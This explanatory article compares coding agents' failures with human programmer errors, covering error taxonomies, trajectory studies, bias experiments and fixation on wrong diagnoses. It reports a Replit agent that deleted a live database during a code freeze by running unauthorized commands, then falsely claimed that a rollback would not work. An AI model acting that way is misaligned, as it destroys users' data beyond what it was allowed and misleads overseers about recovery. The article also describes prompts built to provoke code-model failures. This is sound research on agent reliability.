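# Coding agent failures compared with human programmer errors

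## How programmer errors and agent failures are studied

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until it declares a task done. Developers now give agents work that programmers used to do themselves, and many of the agents' mistakes are ones that programmers also make. Agents get stuck on a wrong diagnosis, write tests that cannot fail, offer fixes that break something else, and occasionally delete data that was still needed. Researchers have analysed programmers' errors since at least the early 1980s, but research on agents' failures is much younger. Comparing the two is useful in practice because code review and testing developed around human errors and may work less well if agents make different kinds of errors.

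### One bug report, start to finish

Suppose that a user of a calendar library, a package of date functions that other programs call, reports that it accepts 29 February 2100 as a real date. The date doesn't exist, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A coding agent starts with the text of the report and a copy of the project's code. It lists the files, searches them for the word "leap", and opens a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It writes and runs a short script, which confirms that the library accepts the date. Then it edits the condition, runs the script again, runs the project's own tests, and submits a patch, the set of code changes it offers as a fix.

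Every turn of this loop has the same parts. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define an agent's trajectory on a task as the sequence

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

where t is a "thought", a passage the model generates about what to do next, a is an action such as a search or a test run, and r is the result that comes back. The result goes into the model's input for the following turn, so the next command can depend on what the last one did. Bouzenia and Pradel sorted the actions into eight kinds: exploring files, locating the suspect code, searching, reproducing the bug, generating a fix, running tests, refactoring (tidying code) and explaining. They chose these categories because developers do much the same when they debug. Agents need not take the steps in order, and their makers usually cap the number of turns. One of the three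 agents in the study stopped at 40, another at 100.

On a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing agents, a program applies the agent's patch, runs tests and records a pass or a fail. In a working project, the patch usually arrives as a pull request, and a developer reviews it before merging it into the code.

### Errors, faults and failures

Programmers use "bug" for several different things, which *Basics of Software Testing* (Mathur, 2006) separates into errors, faults and failures. An error is a mistake in someone's thought or action, a fault is the resulting defect in the code, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that occurs when the faulty code runs. In the calendar library, the programmer's error was believing that every fourth year is a leap year. The fault was the incorrect condition in the function, which did no harm until someone asked about 1900 or 2100. The failure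 was the wrong result the user then got.

Mathur concedes that "error" has no widely accepted definition. The word has a further meaning in the programming language Python, which usually prints a message naming a type of error, such as "TypeError" or "ModuleNotFoundError", when code fails as it runs. Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Final Code*, counted such messages in 3,977 trajectories from eight agents. Runs with at least one message ended in a successful patch 54.6% of the time, and runs with none 54.4%. Agents often learn something from an error message, which makes the similar rates less surprising. The success rate was lower among runs with many messages, at 37.2% for those with 11 to 15 and 22.6% for those with more than 20. But hard tasks may produce both the messages and the bad patches, so the messages need not be the cause.

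The concepts of fault and failure apply to agents as easily as to people, because code is right or wrong whoever wrote it. The concept of error is harder to apply. A researcher can ask a programmer what she was thinking, but for an agent the researcher has the generated "thought", which may not describe the process that produced the command.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Most research on human error takes its categories from the psychologist James Reason, whose book *Human Error* (1990) distinguishes faulty plans from sound plans that were carried out incorrectly.

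A slip is a careless action in carrying out a sound plan. Nagaria and Hall interviewed 27 professional developers for *How Software Developers Mitigate their Errors when Developing Code*, and one gave the example of "typing commands into the wrong window". A lapse is a failure of memory in carrying out a sound plan, such as forgetting to save a new build configuration (the settings for turning code into a working program). That example comes from *Reducing Software Developer Human Errors by Improving Situation Awareness* (2020), for which Nagaria and Hall asked ten developers to log their own errors. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong, as with the leap-year rule. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes violations as intentional departures from a rule or procedure, usually well-meant and aimed at getting the job done. For example, a developer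 commits a violation by merging an urgent fix without a review they know the team requires, because customers are waiting.

The categories are useful because they call for different remedies. According to HSE, training will not eliminate slips and lapses, because they happen in tasks that people know well. Better task design does more to reduce them. Training does help prevent mistakes. Violations call for workable rules and an explanation of why those rules exist.

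The categories are harder to tell apart than to define. Another of Nagaria and Hall's interviewees described running database queries without knowing whether the database was the test copy or the live one. If a query on the live database deletes customer records, the damage looks the same whether the developer misread the screen, forgot having switched databases, or knew it was live and took the risk. Only the developer's account or a recording of the session can show which of these happened.

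### How one error leads to another

Faults often have more than one cause. Ko and Myers (2004), in *A framework and methodology for studying the causes of software errors*, adapted Reason's scheme to programming by working backwards from the code. They looked for "cognitive breakdowns" of three types. Skill breakdowns happen in practised routine and correspond to slips and lapses. Rule breakdowns happen when a programmer applies a familiar recipe where it doesn't fit, or has learned a bad recipe. Knowledge breakdowns happen in deliberate reasoning, for instance about why a program has failed. For each breakdown they also noted what the programmer was doing, with which tool and on what information. A breakdown can cause another breakdown directly, or it can put a fault in the code that misleads the programmer later. (Ko and Myers call the piece of wrong code a "software error"; in Mathur's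 terms it is a fault.)

Researchers filmed seven student programmers for a total of 895 minutes as they thought aloud while working in Alice, a system for building animated 3D worlds by dragging commands into place. One participant was writing a Pac-Man game in which the character should bounce once he has eaten every dot. She got the logic of that condition wrong and left out one dot because she assumed the condition already included it, just off-screen. As a result, Pac-Man bounced after eating a single dot. She considered only one explanation, which was false, and the change she made because of it set him bouncing immediately. By then she had moved the camera to look down on him from above, where the bounce did not show, so she concluded that the problem was gone. Twenty minutes later she moved the camera again, saw him bouncing, and blamed the code she had changed most recently, although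 the original condition was still wrong.

Ko and Myers identified 159 breakdowns and 102 faults across seven programmers, and 33 of the faults led to further faults. False ideas about why a program had failed made up about 18% of the breakdowns but led to nearly all of the breakdowns in modifying code. The sample was small, four of the seven programmers were new to Alice, and the analysis covered only failures that a programmer noticed and called wrong. A second analyst reanalyzed a random tenth of the failures and agreed with about 93% of the skill, rule and knowledge labels but fewer of the finer ones, so the broad categories are more reliable than the subtypes.

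### What researchers can see of programmers

Having programmers think aloud as they work lets researchers observe errors about as directly as any method allows, but it is slow. Ko and Myers spent about 40 hours analysing 15 hours of video. The method also assumes that talking does not disturb the work, and Ko and Myers knew of no study that had tested this for programming. Interviews cover more people with less effort, but they are limited by what people remember. The developers Nagaria and Hall interviewed said more about the reasons for their errors and the consequences than about the errors themselves.

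Researchers can study errors at a far larger scale by mining project histories. Software projects record every change, so researchers can search for thousands of fixes and trace each one back to the code that needed it. The evidence comes from real work, but it includes only faults that somebody found, and researchers have to guess at the thinking behind them. Marian Petre, who studies software designers at work, said in a talk for Never Work in Theory (2022) that software research mostly studies errors retrospectively like this. Spreadsheet researchers also have to guess at the thinking behind errors. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) warns that errors of planning and memory are likely to leave few traces in the finished sheet.

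Laboratory experiments sacrifice realism for control. The experimenter gives everyone the same small task and varies one condition between groups, so that a difference in results can be attributed to that condition. Much of what researchers know about programmers' biases, meaning systematic departures from sound reasoning, comes from such experiments. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reviews the literature up to 2016 and identifies 65 articles, the earliest from 1990, covering 37 biases. Forty-seven of the articles report original data. The studies include 30 experiments, six case studies and five in which participants thought aloud. Mohanani and colleagues caution that showing a bias in a laboratory does not establish that it has a significant effect on real projects, where some biases could cause failure and others might make little difference.

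The total of 65 articles also overstates how much of this research is about programming errors. The largest group, 21 articles, concerns project management, much of it about estimating how long work will take, and only 12 articles concern writing code. Overconfidence, the third most studied bias, appears in 16 articles, but 15 of those are about management. The two most studied biases are more useful for a comparison with agents. Anchoring appears in 26 articles, and confirmation bias, which means seeking or favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, appears in 23. Anchoring first meant sticking too closely to an initial number, but Mohanani and colleagues note that researchers now also use the term for clinging to any initial information, such as a first guess about where a bug is. None of the 65 articles gives strong evidence that a technique for reducing a bias works.

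### What researchers can see of agents

An agent's trajectory resembles a think-aloud transcript, and researchers read it in much the same way. Bouzenia and Pradel hand-labelled about 14,000 pairs of neighbouring parts from 120 trajectories. For example, they marked a "misinterpretation" where a test failed and the agent concluded in its next thought that the bug was fixed. The Pac-Man programmer's false conclusion would fit that label fairly well, although her display hid the failure, whereas the agent's input contains the failed test.

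Benchmarks supply many agent trajectories. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Because many agents attempt the same 500 tasks, researchers can compare them directly, which is hard to arrange with working programmers. But the benchmark's makers chose the projects and tasks, and success means only that the tests pass. Majgaonkar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* that a pass-or-fail score leaves out much of what separates good runs from bad ones, such as whether the agent abandons an unproductive search. Chen and colleagues also found three bugs in the benchmark's own software that affected scoring, and its maintainers confirmed them.

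Logs of real sessions show agents working on tasks that developers wanted done. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the logs. These developers are early adopters, and other agent users may work differently. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines logs from the same tool with chat histories from public projects, for a total of 20,574 sessions.

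Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected agent logs without needing volunteers. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, runs agents on its own servers and publishes the logs for public projects. From these logs, they gathered 635,886 sessions in 40,565 projects, including sessions that crashed or whose work nobody merged. The average log contains 45.6 tool calls, which are individual commands such as opening a file or running a test. Nearly every session comes from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, and a quarter of the records do not name the underlying model. The collection does not include private projects or agents run on developers' own machines.

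Mined pull requests are the easiest evidence to collect and the most similar to a human project's history. They show what the agent submitted, how reviewers responded and whether the patch was merged. Richards and colleagues point out that pull requests do not show which files the agent read or whether it ran the tests. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a rejected pull request resulted from a wrong diagnosis, a skipped test or an unclear request.

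Agents leave far more records of their work than programmers do, but someone still has to decide what went wrong in each run, which limits how many can be studied. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled 120 runs by hand, a sample closer in size to those in studies of programmers than to the hundreds of thousands of agent logs now available.

Agent findings also date quickly. Bouzenia and Pradel described their 2025 paper as the first in-depth study of its kind. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues presented results on agents released between October 2024 and January 2025, the best of which solved 64.6% of the tasks. Two successive versions of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, account for 43% of sessions in the logs that Richards and colleagues collected from May 2025 to September 2026. A failure rate from any of these studies applies to particular agents at a particular time. The 1990s experiments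 on programmers have aged better because human memory and attention have not changed since. For agents, the circumstances in which a failure occurs are probably a safer guide to later systems than its frequency.

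## What makes an agent failure humanlike or novel

An agent's failure can look like a programmer's error but have little else in common with it. Suppose the agent working on the calendar library wrongly decides that the fault is in the code that reads dates from text, and keeps editing that code even though its script still accepts 29 February 2100. Programmers get stuck this way too, but a reviewer can apply what they know about why programmers get stuck and how they get unstuck only if the agent is stuck for similar reasons.

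### Three degrees of likeness

Two failures match in form if they look the same to an observer. To show a match, a researcher needs an agent's trajectory and a documented human error that fit the same description. The description has to be fairly narrow, since "edited the wrong code" would fit many failures. A better description is "kept editing the same function after three test results contradicted the diagnosis".

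Human and agent failures match in conditions if they arise in the same circumstances and the same remedies reduce them. To show this, a researcher has to vary a circumstance and see whether programmers and agents both respond, because one case of each is not enough. For example, half of the programmers and half of the agent runs could get a bug report that includes a wrong guess about the fault. If the guess makes both groups more likely to get stuck, and having to write down a second possible explanation helps both, that is good evidence of a match in conditions.

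Human and agent failures have the same cause if the same kind of process produces them. To show this, a researcher needs an account of the process in people, an account of the process in the model, and evidence that the two correspond. Similar behaviour is not enough, and neither is a shared remedy, because the same remedy can work on different causes. For example, writing down a second explanation might help a programmer by loosening her attachment to the first, while it might help an agent only because the extra text in the model's input makes a different next command more likely.

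A failure is humanlike if it matches a documented human error in both form and conditions. It is novel if no documented human error has the same form, or if one does but arises in different conditions. The definitions leave out cause because researchers can rarely test it. Often nobody has tested the conditions either, which leaves open whether the failure is humanlike or novel.

### An agent that "panicked"

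In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody may change the running system. According to Fortune (2025), when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorized commands and "panicking in response to empty queries". Tom's Hardware quotes another reply in which the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking".

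The deletion resembles a human error in form, because programmers have wiped live databases too, but it is unknown whether it happens under similar conditions. Testing this would require running the agent many times, with and without the unexpected empty results, to see whether those results make rash commands more common. There is a hint from another system in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which mentions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes generated expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. But a losing position could produce both the alarmed language and the worse reasoning.

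The word "panicked" is very weak evidence about the cause. The agent used it afterwards, when asked for its reasons, and it is the kind of thing people write after doing something rash. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the data, would not work. He then recovered the data himself.

Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. This would also protect a company from a panicking programmer, a typing slip or a misunderstood request, so the fix is weak evidence of what went wrong.

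### The argument from human text

There is a general reason to expect agents to err as people do, which is that they learned from text that people wrote. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, give one of the fullest recent versions of the argument, though they credit the idea to earlier writers. Their subject is AI assistants in general. Applied to programming errors, the argument has four premises:

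1. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of documents, most of them by people. This stage is called pretraining.
2. Those documents contain people's bad reasoning as well as their good reasoning.
3. To predict the documents accurately, the model has to learn the patterns behind them, including the writers' beliefs, goals and typical mistakes.
4. The later training that turns the model into an assistant selects and refines these patterns and does not replace them.

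If all four hold, an agent should tend to make the mistakes that people make.

Pretraining documents contain bad reasoning, but this may be less true of programming than of other subjects. A project's history records the finished fix but usually not the time its author spent looking in the wrong file. Forum threads preserve more of the failed attempts. A model might therefore learn more about faulty code than about faulty debugging from human text.

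Research on models' internal workings gives some support to the idea that they learn the patterns behind the text. Marks and colleagues describe experiments on activity patterns that appear when a model processes text about people being secretive, sarcastic or sycophantic. When researchers artificially strengthened one of these patterns, the assistant began to behave that way. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those the model acquires later, so researchers may find a disproportionate number of them.

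Some model errors don't look inherited from humans. Models good at advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out in its reasoning that the sum was correct, answered "No", and then took the answer back. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still imitating a humanlike character but doing it badly, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will give the characters false beliefs about it. This is plausible, but it makes the argument less useful for predicting errors, because an agent's error could be either an inherited human mistake or a failed imitation, and only testing can distinguish the two.

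The premise about later training is the most doubtful for coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* notes that developers now also train models by rewarding outcomes that a program can check, such as whether generated code passes its tests. A habit that a model learns from these rewards may not have come from human writing.

Even if every premise holds, it follows only that agent failures resemble human errors in form and perhaps in the conditions under which they occur. Their causes can still differ. A programmer who clings to her first idea does so because of how her attention and memory work. A model could behave similarly because it reproduces the way such programmers write.

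### Experiments on where model biases come from

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, replaces what a model picked up in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues chose two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each with its own instruction dataset of requests and good answers. They fine-tuned each model on its own dataset and, separately, on the other model's, and repeated each combination three times with different random seeds.

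They then measured 32 biases by giving each model pairs of prompts. In a test of anchoring, both prompts ask what share of a budget to allocate, but one first asks whether the share will be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shifted in the direction the bias predicts. Most of the tests came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which found each of 30 biases in at least some of 20 models.

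Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a standard measure of clustering quality, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Even the grouping by pretraining was loose. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in two other model families, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. All four models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and none of the tests involved debugging.

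OLMo showed the opposite of the human bias on two of the tests, so these results don't prove that models inherit human biases. After its original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing, and −0.32 on one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the other's data, most of the resulting versions kept the direction of the original scores. So pretraining on largely human text seems to have left OLMo with tendencies opposite to the human ones. Itzhak and colleagues leave open what in pretraining produces a bias.

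Fine-tuning still plays a part, since OLMo's scores on both tests were close to zero before it. Itzhak and colleagues think that fine-tuning brings out a tendency already in the model, whereas *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning introduced biases. Fine-tuning can also make models less like people. In a study described in the survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), popular models generally failed to reproduce the biases in people's answers to opinion questionnaires, especially after training on human ratings. The argument from human text gives a reason to look for human errors in agents, but whether agents make those errors still has to be checked.

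### Whether a bias label explains anything

Saying that an agent stuck to its wrong diagnosis because of anchoring names the behaviour without explaining its cause. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) makes the related point that, in experiments on language models, similar behaviour in people and models is not evidence of equivalent underlying processes. Studies of programmers have a milder version of this problem, because observers usually infer a bias from what the programmer did and said.

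The best reply is that overseeing an agent may require only knowledge of its behaviour. A reviewer who knows when an agent is likely to delete the wrong files can check those cases without knowing why it happens. There is an early example in Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*. They used human biases to guess how code models would fail, and then built prompts to provoke the failures. Their main subject was OpenAI's original Codex, which completed a piece of code from a description and could not run commands. (OpenAI later reused the name for a coding agent.)

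Jones and Steinhardt based one guess about how Codex might fail on framing effects, in which irrelevant wording changes people's choices. They placed an unrelated function above each of 164 programming problems. The function ended in a useless line, such as a "not implemented" message. Codex solved 32.9% of the original problems, but only between 2.4% and 10.6% with the extra function, depending on the line. On average, it copied that line into 81% of its answers.

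Another guess came from attribute substitution, people's habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for code that would delete only files that used every package in a given list. With one or two packages, Codex got 90% of the prompts right. With three or more, at least 80% of the prompts produced code that would delete files it should have kept, often because the code removed any file that used even one of the packages. Jones and Steinhardt found this harmful failure by starting from a known human bias, without knowing how the model worked internally.

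These failures resembled human errors only loosely, however. Jones and Steinhardt did not give the programming prompts to programmers, and it is hard to imagine many programmers copying "not implemented" from an unrelated function. They suggest a non-psychological explanation, which is that unfinished functions in public code may often follow one another, so a model that predicts likely code will leave the next one unfinished too. They also warn that models may err in ways that no known system does, which a list of human biases would not reveal.

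The reply therefore succeeds where someone has tested the behaviour in the conditions that matter. It is weaker when a developer switches to a new model or gives an agent unfamiliar work, because nobody can be confident that a pattern will continue if they don't know its cause. For example, the 2024 survey reports that GPT-3 gave intuitive wrong answers to trick questions from psychology, much as people do, but the later ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided these mistakes.

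### How comparisons go wrong

In *A Tale from the Trenches*, Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2020) watched ten developers at work and found that they later reversed 1,104 of 2,084 actions, or 53%. In the first release of the *SWE-chat* logs, in April 2026, 56% of the code that agents wrote did not survive into commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. One might conclude from these similar figures that agents waste about as much effort as people do.

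But the figures measure different things. Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted actions, such as reading a file, moving between files, running a program or thinking through a change. They classed an action as reversed if the developer had to undo, redo or discard it. *SWE-chat* counts lines of code. A programmer might search three wrong files for the leap-year rule before finding the right one and correcting a single line. Many of her actions would not have contributed to the fix, but all of her code would survive, so an agent that did the same would score 100% in *SWE-chat*.

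The person who rejects the code also differs. The developers in the field study reversed their own work, whereas most of the lost agent code was lost because the user chose not to commit it. The survival of agent code therefore depends on how carefully the user checks it. In the newer release of *SWE-chat*, 65.0% of agent code survived in sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code, compared with 55.9% where the agent and user shared the writing. The agents may have done better work in the first group, or their users may have checked less.

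Some of the agents' worst sessions are also missing, because a user who abandons all of an agent's output never commits the log. The data could also make agents look worse than they are, if users delete an agent's lines and rewrite the same idea elsewhere. This seems to be rare, since in a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

The 44% figure had risen to 59.4% by September 2026. Over the same period, the collection more than tripled in size and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%, so the rise could reflect better agents, a different mix of agents or different users.

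The human figure of 53% is no more stable. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi et al., 2026) used the same definition of a reversal to study 14 developers who worked with language models. They reversed about 29% of the actions that involved a model and a smaller share of the rest, so their overall rate was far below 53%. The new tools may not explain the difference, because the people and tasks also differed, and the study counted new kinds of action, such as writing a prompt or ignoring a suggestion. But using 53% as the human rate means relying on ten people who worked before these tools existed.

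Whether a failure counts as humanlike also depends on which humans a researcher picks for the comparison. Half of the developers in the 2026 study were students, and the ten in the earlier study had a median of two years' experience. An agent's failure might match an error that is common among beginners but that experienced developers almost never make. Calling that failure "humanlike" without naming the group would mislead a team of experts.

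Many studies of real use count a failure only when someone complains. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* includes an episode only if the developer objected or corrected the agent in the chat, so it excludes problems the developer silently fixed or never noticed. The overall rate of these episodes fell over time, which could mean that agents improved or that developers objected less. Human bug records also miss problems nobody noticed, but not necessarily to the same extent.

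Large studies also rely on language models to label the failures. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a model's first pass produced 29,896 episodes, and a second pass kept only 53.9% of them. Some of the discarded episodes described behaviour the developer had never objected to. When the model labelled the causes of the remaining episodes, its labels matched the experts' final ones 72% of the time. The two experts had agreed on only 65% of causes before discussing them. Counts of how often agents fail for a given reason are therefore rough, even when they come from thousands of sessions.

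### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

In a fair comparison, programmers and agents would work from the same bug reports and the same copy of the code, with the same tools and with limits on time or turns set in advance. Researchers would count the same thing for both, such as edits made after a test result had contradicted the diagnosis, and would include every attempt, even abandoned ones. They would report how experienced the programmers were and which model the agent used. The judges would not know whether a programmer or an agent had produced the work.

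Raw failure rates depend on the choice of tasks, people and model, so it is more informative to compare how much a change in circumstances affects each group. Suppose that a misleading hint in the bug report raises the share of programmers who get stuck from 10% to 30%, and the share of agent runs that get stuck from 2% to 6%. The agents get stuck far less often, but the hint triples the rate in both groups, which is evidence that the failure occurs under similar conditions in both. If neither the hint nor the other things that get programmers stuck had any effect on the agents, the agents' failure would be novel, even if it looked like a human one.

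## Fixation on a wrong diagnosis

Fixation means adjusting an initial assumption about a problem too little when evidence contradicts it. One example is the agent that keeps editing the calendar library's date-reading code after its script has shown that the bug is still there.

Carrying on with a diagnosis can be called fixation only after evidence contradicts it. Until then, it is ordinary persistence, which hard bugs often need. In cases of sunk cost, a programmer may have stopped believing in an approach but stay with it because of the hours already spent. Looping, in which a person or an agent repeats the same command or submits the same code, need not involve a diagnosis. These behaviours can look alike in a recording, so to call a case fixation, a researcher has to find the initial assumption, the evidence against it, and later steps that still depend on it.

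### Fixation in ten working developers

The most detailed evidence on programmers comes from the field study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Its ten developers all worked at one American startup, and each thought aloud during a session of up to an hour. One researcher sat beside the developer and another followed the recording from a separate room. The team then looked for signs of bias in each of the developers' 2,084 actions.

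They linked 953 actions (46%) to at least one bias. The developers later reversed 79.6% of these, compared with 30.5% of the other actions. Fixation was the most common of the ten bias categories, with 477 actions, and the developers reversed 428 of them. Convenience, or taking the easiest route, came next with 245 actions and 198 reversals. Sunk cost shared a separate category with the habit of accepting defaults, which together contained only 62 actions.

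One participant, P4, had written a database query that returned nothing. He decided that its syntax was wrong and searched the documentation for the right form. Meanwhile his programming environment had stopped working and his code had lost its coloured highlighting, but he was concentrating on the syntax and didn't notice. He tried five versions of the query before he saw the problem and restarted the environment. He then had to try all five again, because the earlier results were invalid. His belief that the syntax was at fault led to 91 reversed actions, which had taken 699 seconds (nearly 12 minutes).

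Chattopadhyay and colleagues noticed that developers were more prone to fixation when debugging, which involved many small changes and quick checks, whereas preconceptions played a larger part when they wrote new features. Developers may underestimate how often they fixate, since the 16 whom the researchers interviewed, most of them from the same company, rated biases of memory, convenience and preconception as the most frequent.

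The sample is small, and the researchers had to infer the biases from what people said and did. Three of them settled the bias labels by discussion, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently. They could also see which actions a developer later reversed, which may have made them more likely to find a bias there. In three of the ten categories the developers reversed every single action, as one would expect if the outcome had influenced the labels. The study is therefore better evidence that fixation happens in ordinary work than of how much it costs. (The abstract of a shorter version, Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, gives the share of all actions involving bias as about 70%, but that figure applies only to reversed actions.)

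Psychologists have studied a related effect, called mental set, for much longer. In Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments of 1942, people had to measure out amounts of water using jars of different sizes. After several problems with the same long solution, most people kept using it on later problems that had a much shorter one. A mental set comes from practice on earlier problems, whereas P4's fixation began with a guess about the problem he was working on.

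### Why falling success rates don't show fixation

*The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) seems to show the same thing in language models, though it did not test coding agents. Adnan and Kuhn tested 18 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and gave each model up to five chances to debug its answer. They concluded that most models lose 60 to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. The models wrote single functions and could not search a project or run commands of their own, and most were small or old even in 2025.

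Adnan and Kuhn fitted each model's results to an exponential curve,

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

where E(t) is the model's effectiveness at attempt t, E₀ is its initial effectiveness, and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, which gives a half-life of 1.5 attempts. For one version of GPT-3.5 it was 1.33, a half-life of about half an attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, which left too few points for a curve.

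Adnan and Kuhn suggest that models keep exploiting a failing approach when they should be exploring others, which is close to fixation. But their measure of effectiveness, which comes from *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, 2025), allows a simpler explanation. It divides the number of problems solved at an attempt by the number still unsolved when that attempt began. Models solve the easy problems early, so later attempts face a harder set, and effectiveness could fall even without fixation.

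Suppose that a model works on 1,000 bugs. It has an 80% chance of fixing each of the 500 easy ones on any attempt, and a 5% chance of fixing each of the 500 hard ones. These chances never change, however often it has failed. On average, the results would be:

| Attempt | Easy bugs left at start | Hard bugs left at start | Bugs fixed | Share of remaining bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 425 | 42.5% |
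| 2 | 100 | 475 | 104 | 18.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 451 | 39 | 8.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 429 | 25 | 5.7% |

No attempt here depends on an earlier one, so there is no fixation. The success rate still falls by 58% by the second attempt and 81% by the third, much like the decline that Adnan and Kuhn report. An exponential curve explains more than 99% of the variation in the last column, a fit that they would rate excellent.

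Adnan, Xu and Kuhn suggest a similar explanation, that stronger models fix more in the early attempts and so leave fewer solvable problems for later. The model in their system also saw only its most recent attempt, so a long record of failures could not have caused the decline. A wrong idea could still pass from one attempt to the next through the code.

Real tasks tend to be either easy or hard for a given agent. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Some of the decline in the Debugging Decay Index may still come from fixation, but the curve alone cannot show how much.

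### What agents do after a wrong diagnosis

Trajectories give more direct evidence, because they show what an agent did after something contradicted it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The runs came from seven models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people then checked the run and decided the final labels.

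The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. The most common cause, in 30.7% of failed runs, was an unchecked assumption. In one run, an agent had to create a shared folder in a system directory. It tried sudo, which grants administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". Its next command was to create the folder without sudo and, if that worked, run a second step with sudo. The same message came back, which meant that the folder had been created. The agent instead concluded that it lacked permission, and ended up building the folder, with all its access rules, somewhere else.

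Zhao and colleagues also recorded what agents did after the point from which they never recovered. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mostly kept repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after that point. In another 15%, the agent mostly repeated the same unsuccessful approach. Repairing the wrong problem fits fixation fairly well, although that category could also include agents that moved from one wrong diagnosis to another.

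In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but the agent acted on at least one in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones, counting only signals that came before recovery became impossible. This difference does not prove that ignoring evidence caused the failures, because the annotators worked backwards from known outcomes and harder tasks may produce signals that are harder to use. Continuing despite contrary evidence was the original cause of only 4.1% of failures, so fixation seems to be more important in prolonging failures than in starting them.

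*CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 213 broken programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for running code on graphics chips. Models had up to five attempts to repair each program. The test stopped early if a model got stuck, either by producing the same error three times in a row or by resubmitting its previous code unchanged. GPT-5.4 never resubmitted unchanged code, but 72% of its failures ended with the same error three times in a row. Of GLM-4.7's failures, 51% ended in an unchanged resubmission and 45% in a repeated error.

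A model that resubmits code that has just failed is looping. A repeated error is more ambiguous, because the model could try three different wrong diagnoses and get the same error each time. Someone would have to compare the diagnoses behind the attempts to tell this apart from fixation.

Some of the rigidity in agents looks more like mental set. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) finds that each agent starts tasks with much the same strategy, however complex they are, and that agents that gather context before editing succeed more often. An agent that always edits first may reach a wrong diagnosis out of habit, before it has seen any evidence that could correct it.

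### Restarting with a clean context

A better test of fixation is to restart the agent on the same bug with the original task but none of the messages, commands and results from its first try. Researchers can compare the restarted agent with one that continues the first try, giving both the same number of remaining turns. The bug is equally hard for both, so the selection effect disappears. If the restarted agent does better, something in the earlier run impaired the continuing agent's performance.

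Adnan and Kuhn tried a version of this with nine models. They kept the total at six attempts but cleared the history when the fitted curve had fallen by either 50% or 80%. Seven models solved more problems with either timing. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 72.6% to 82.3% with the earlier restart. The other two, Codestral and Devstral, each solved one fewer problem with the earlier restart but improved with the later one.

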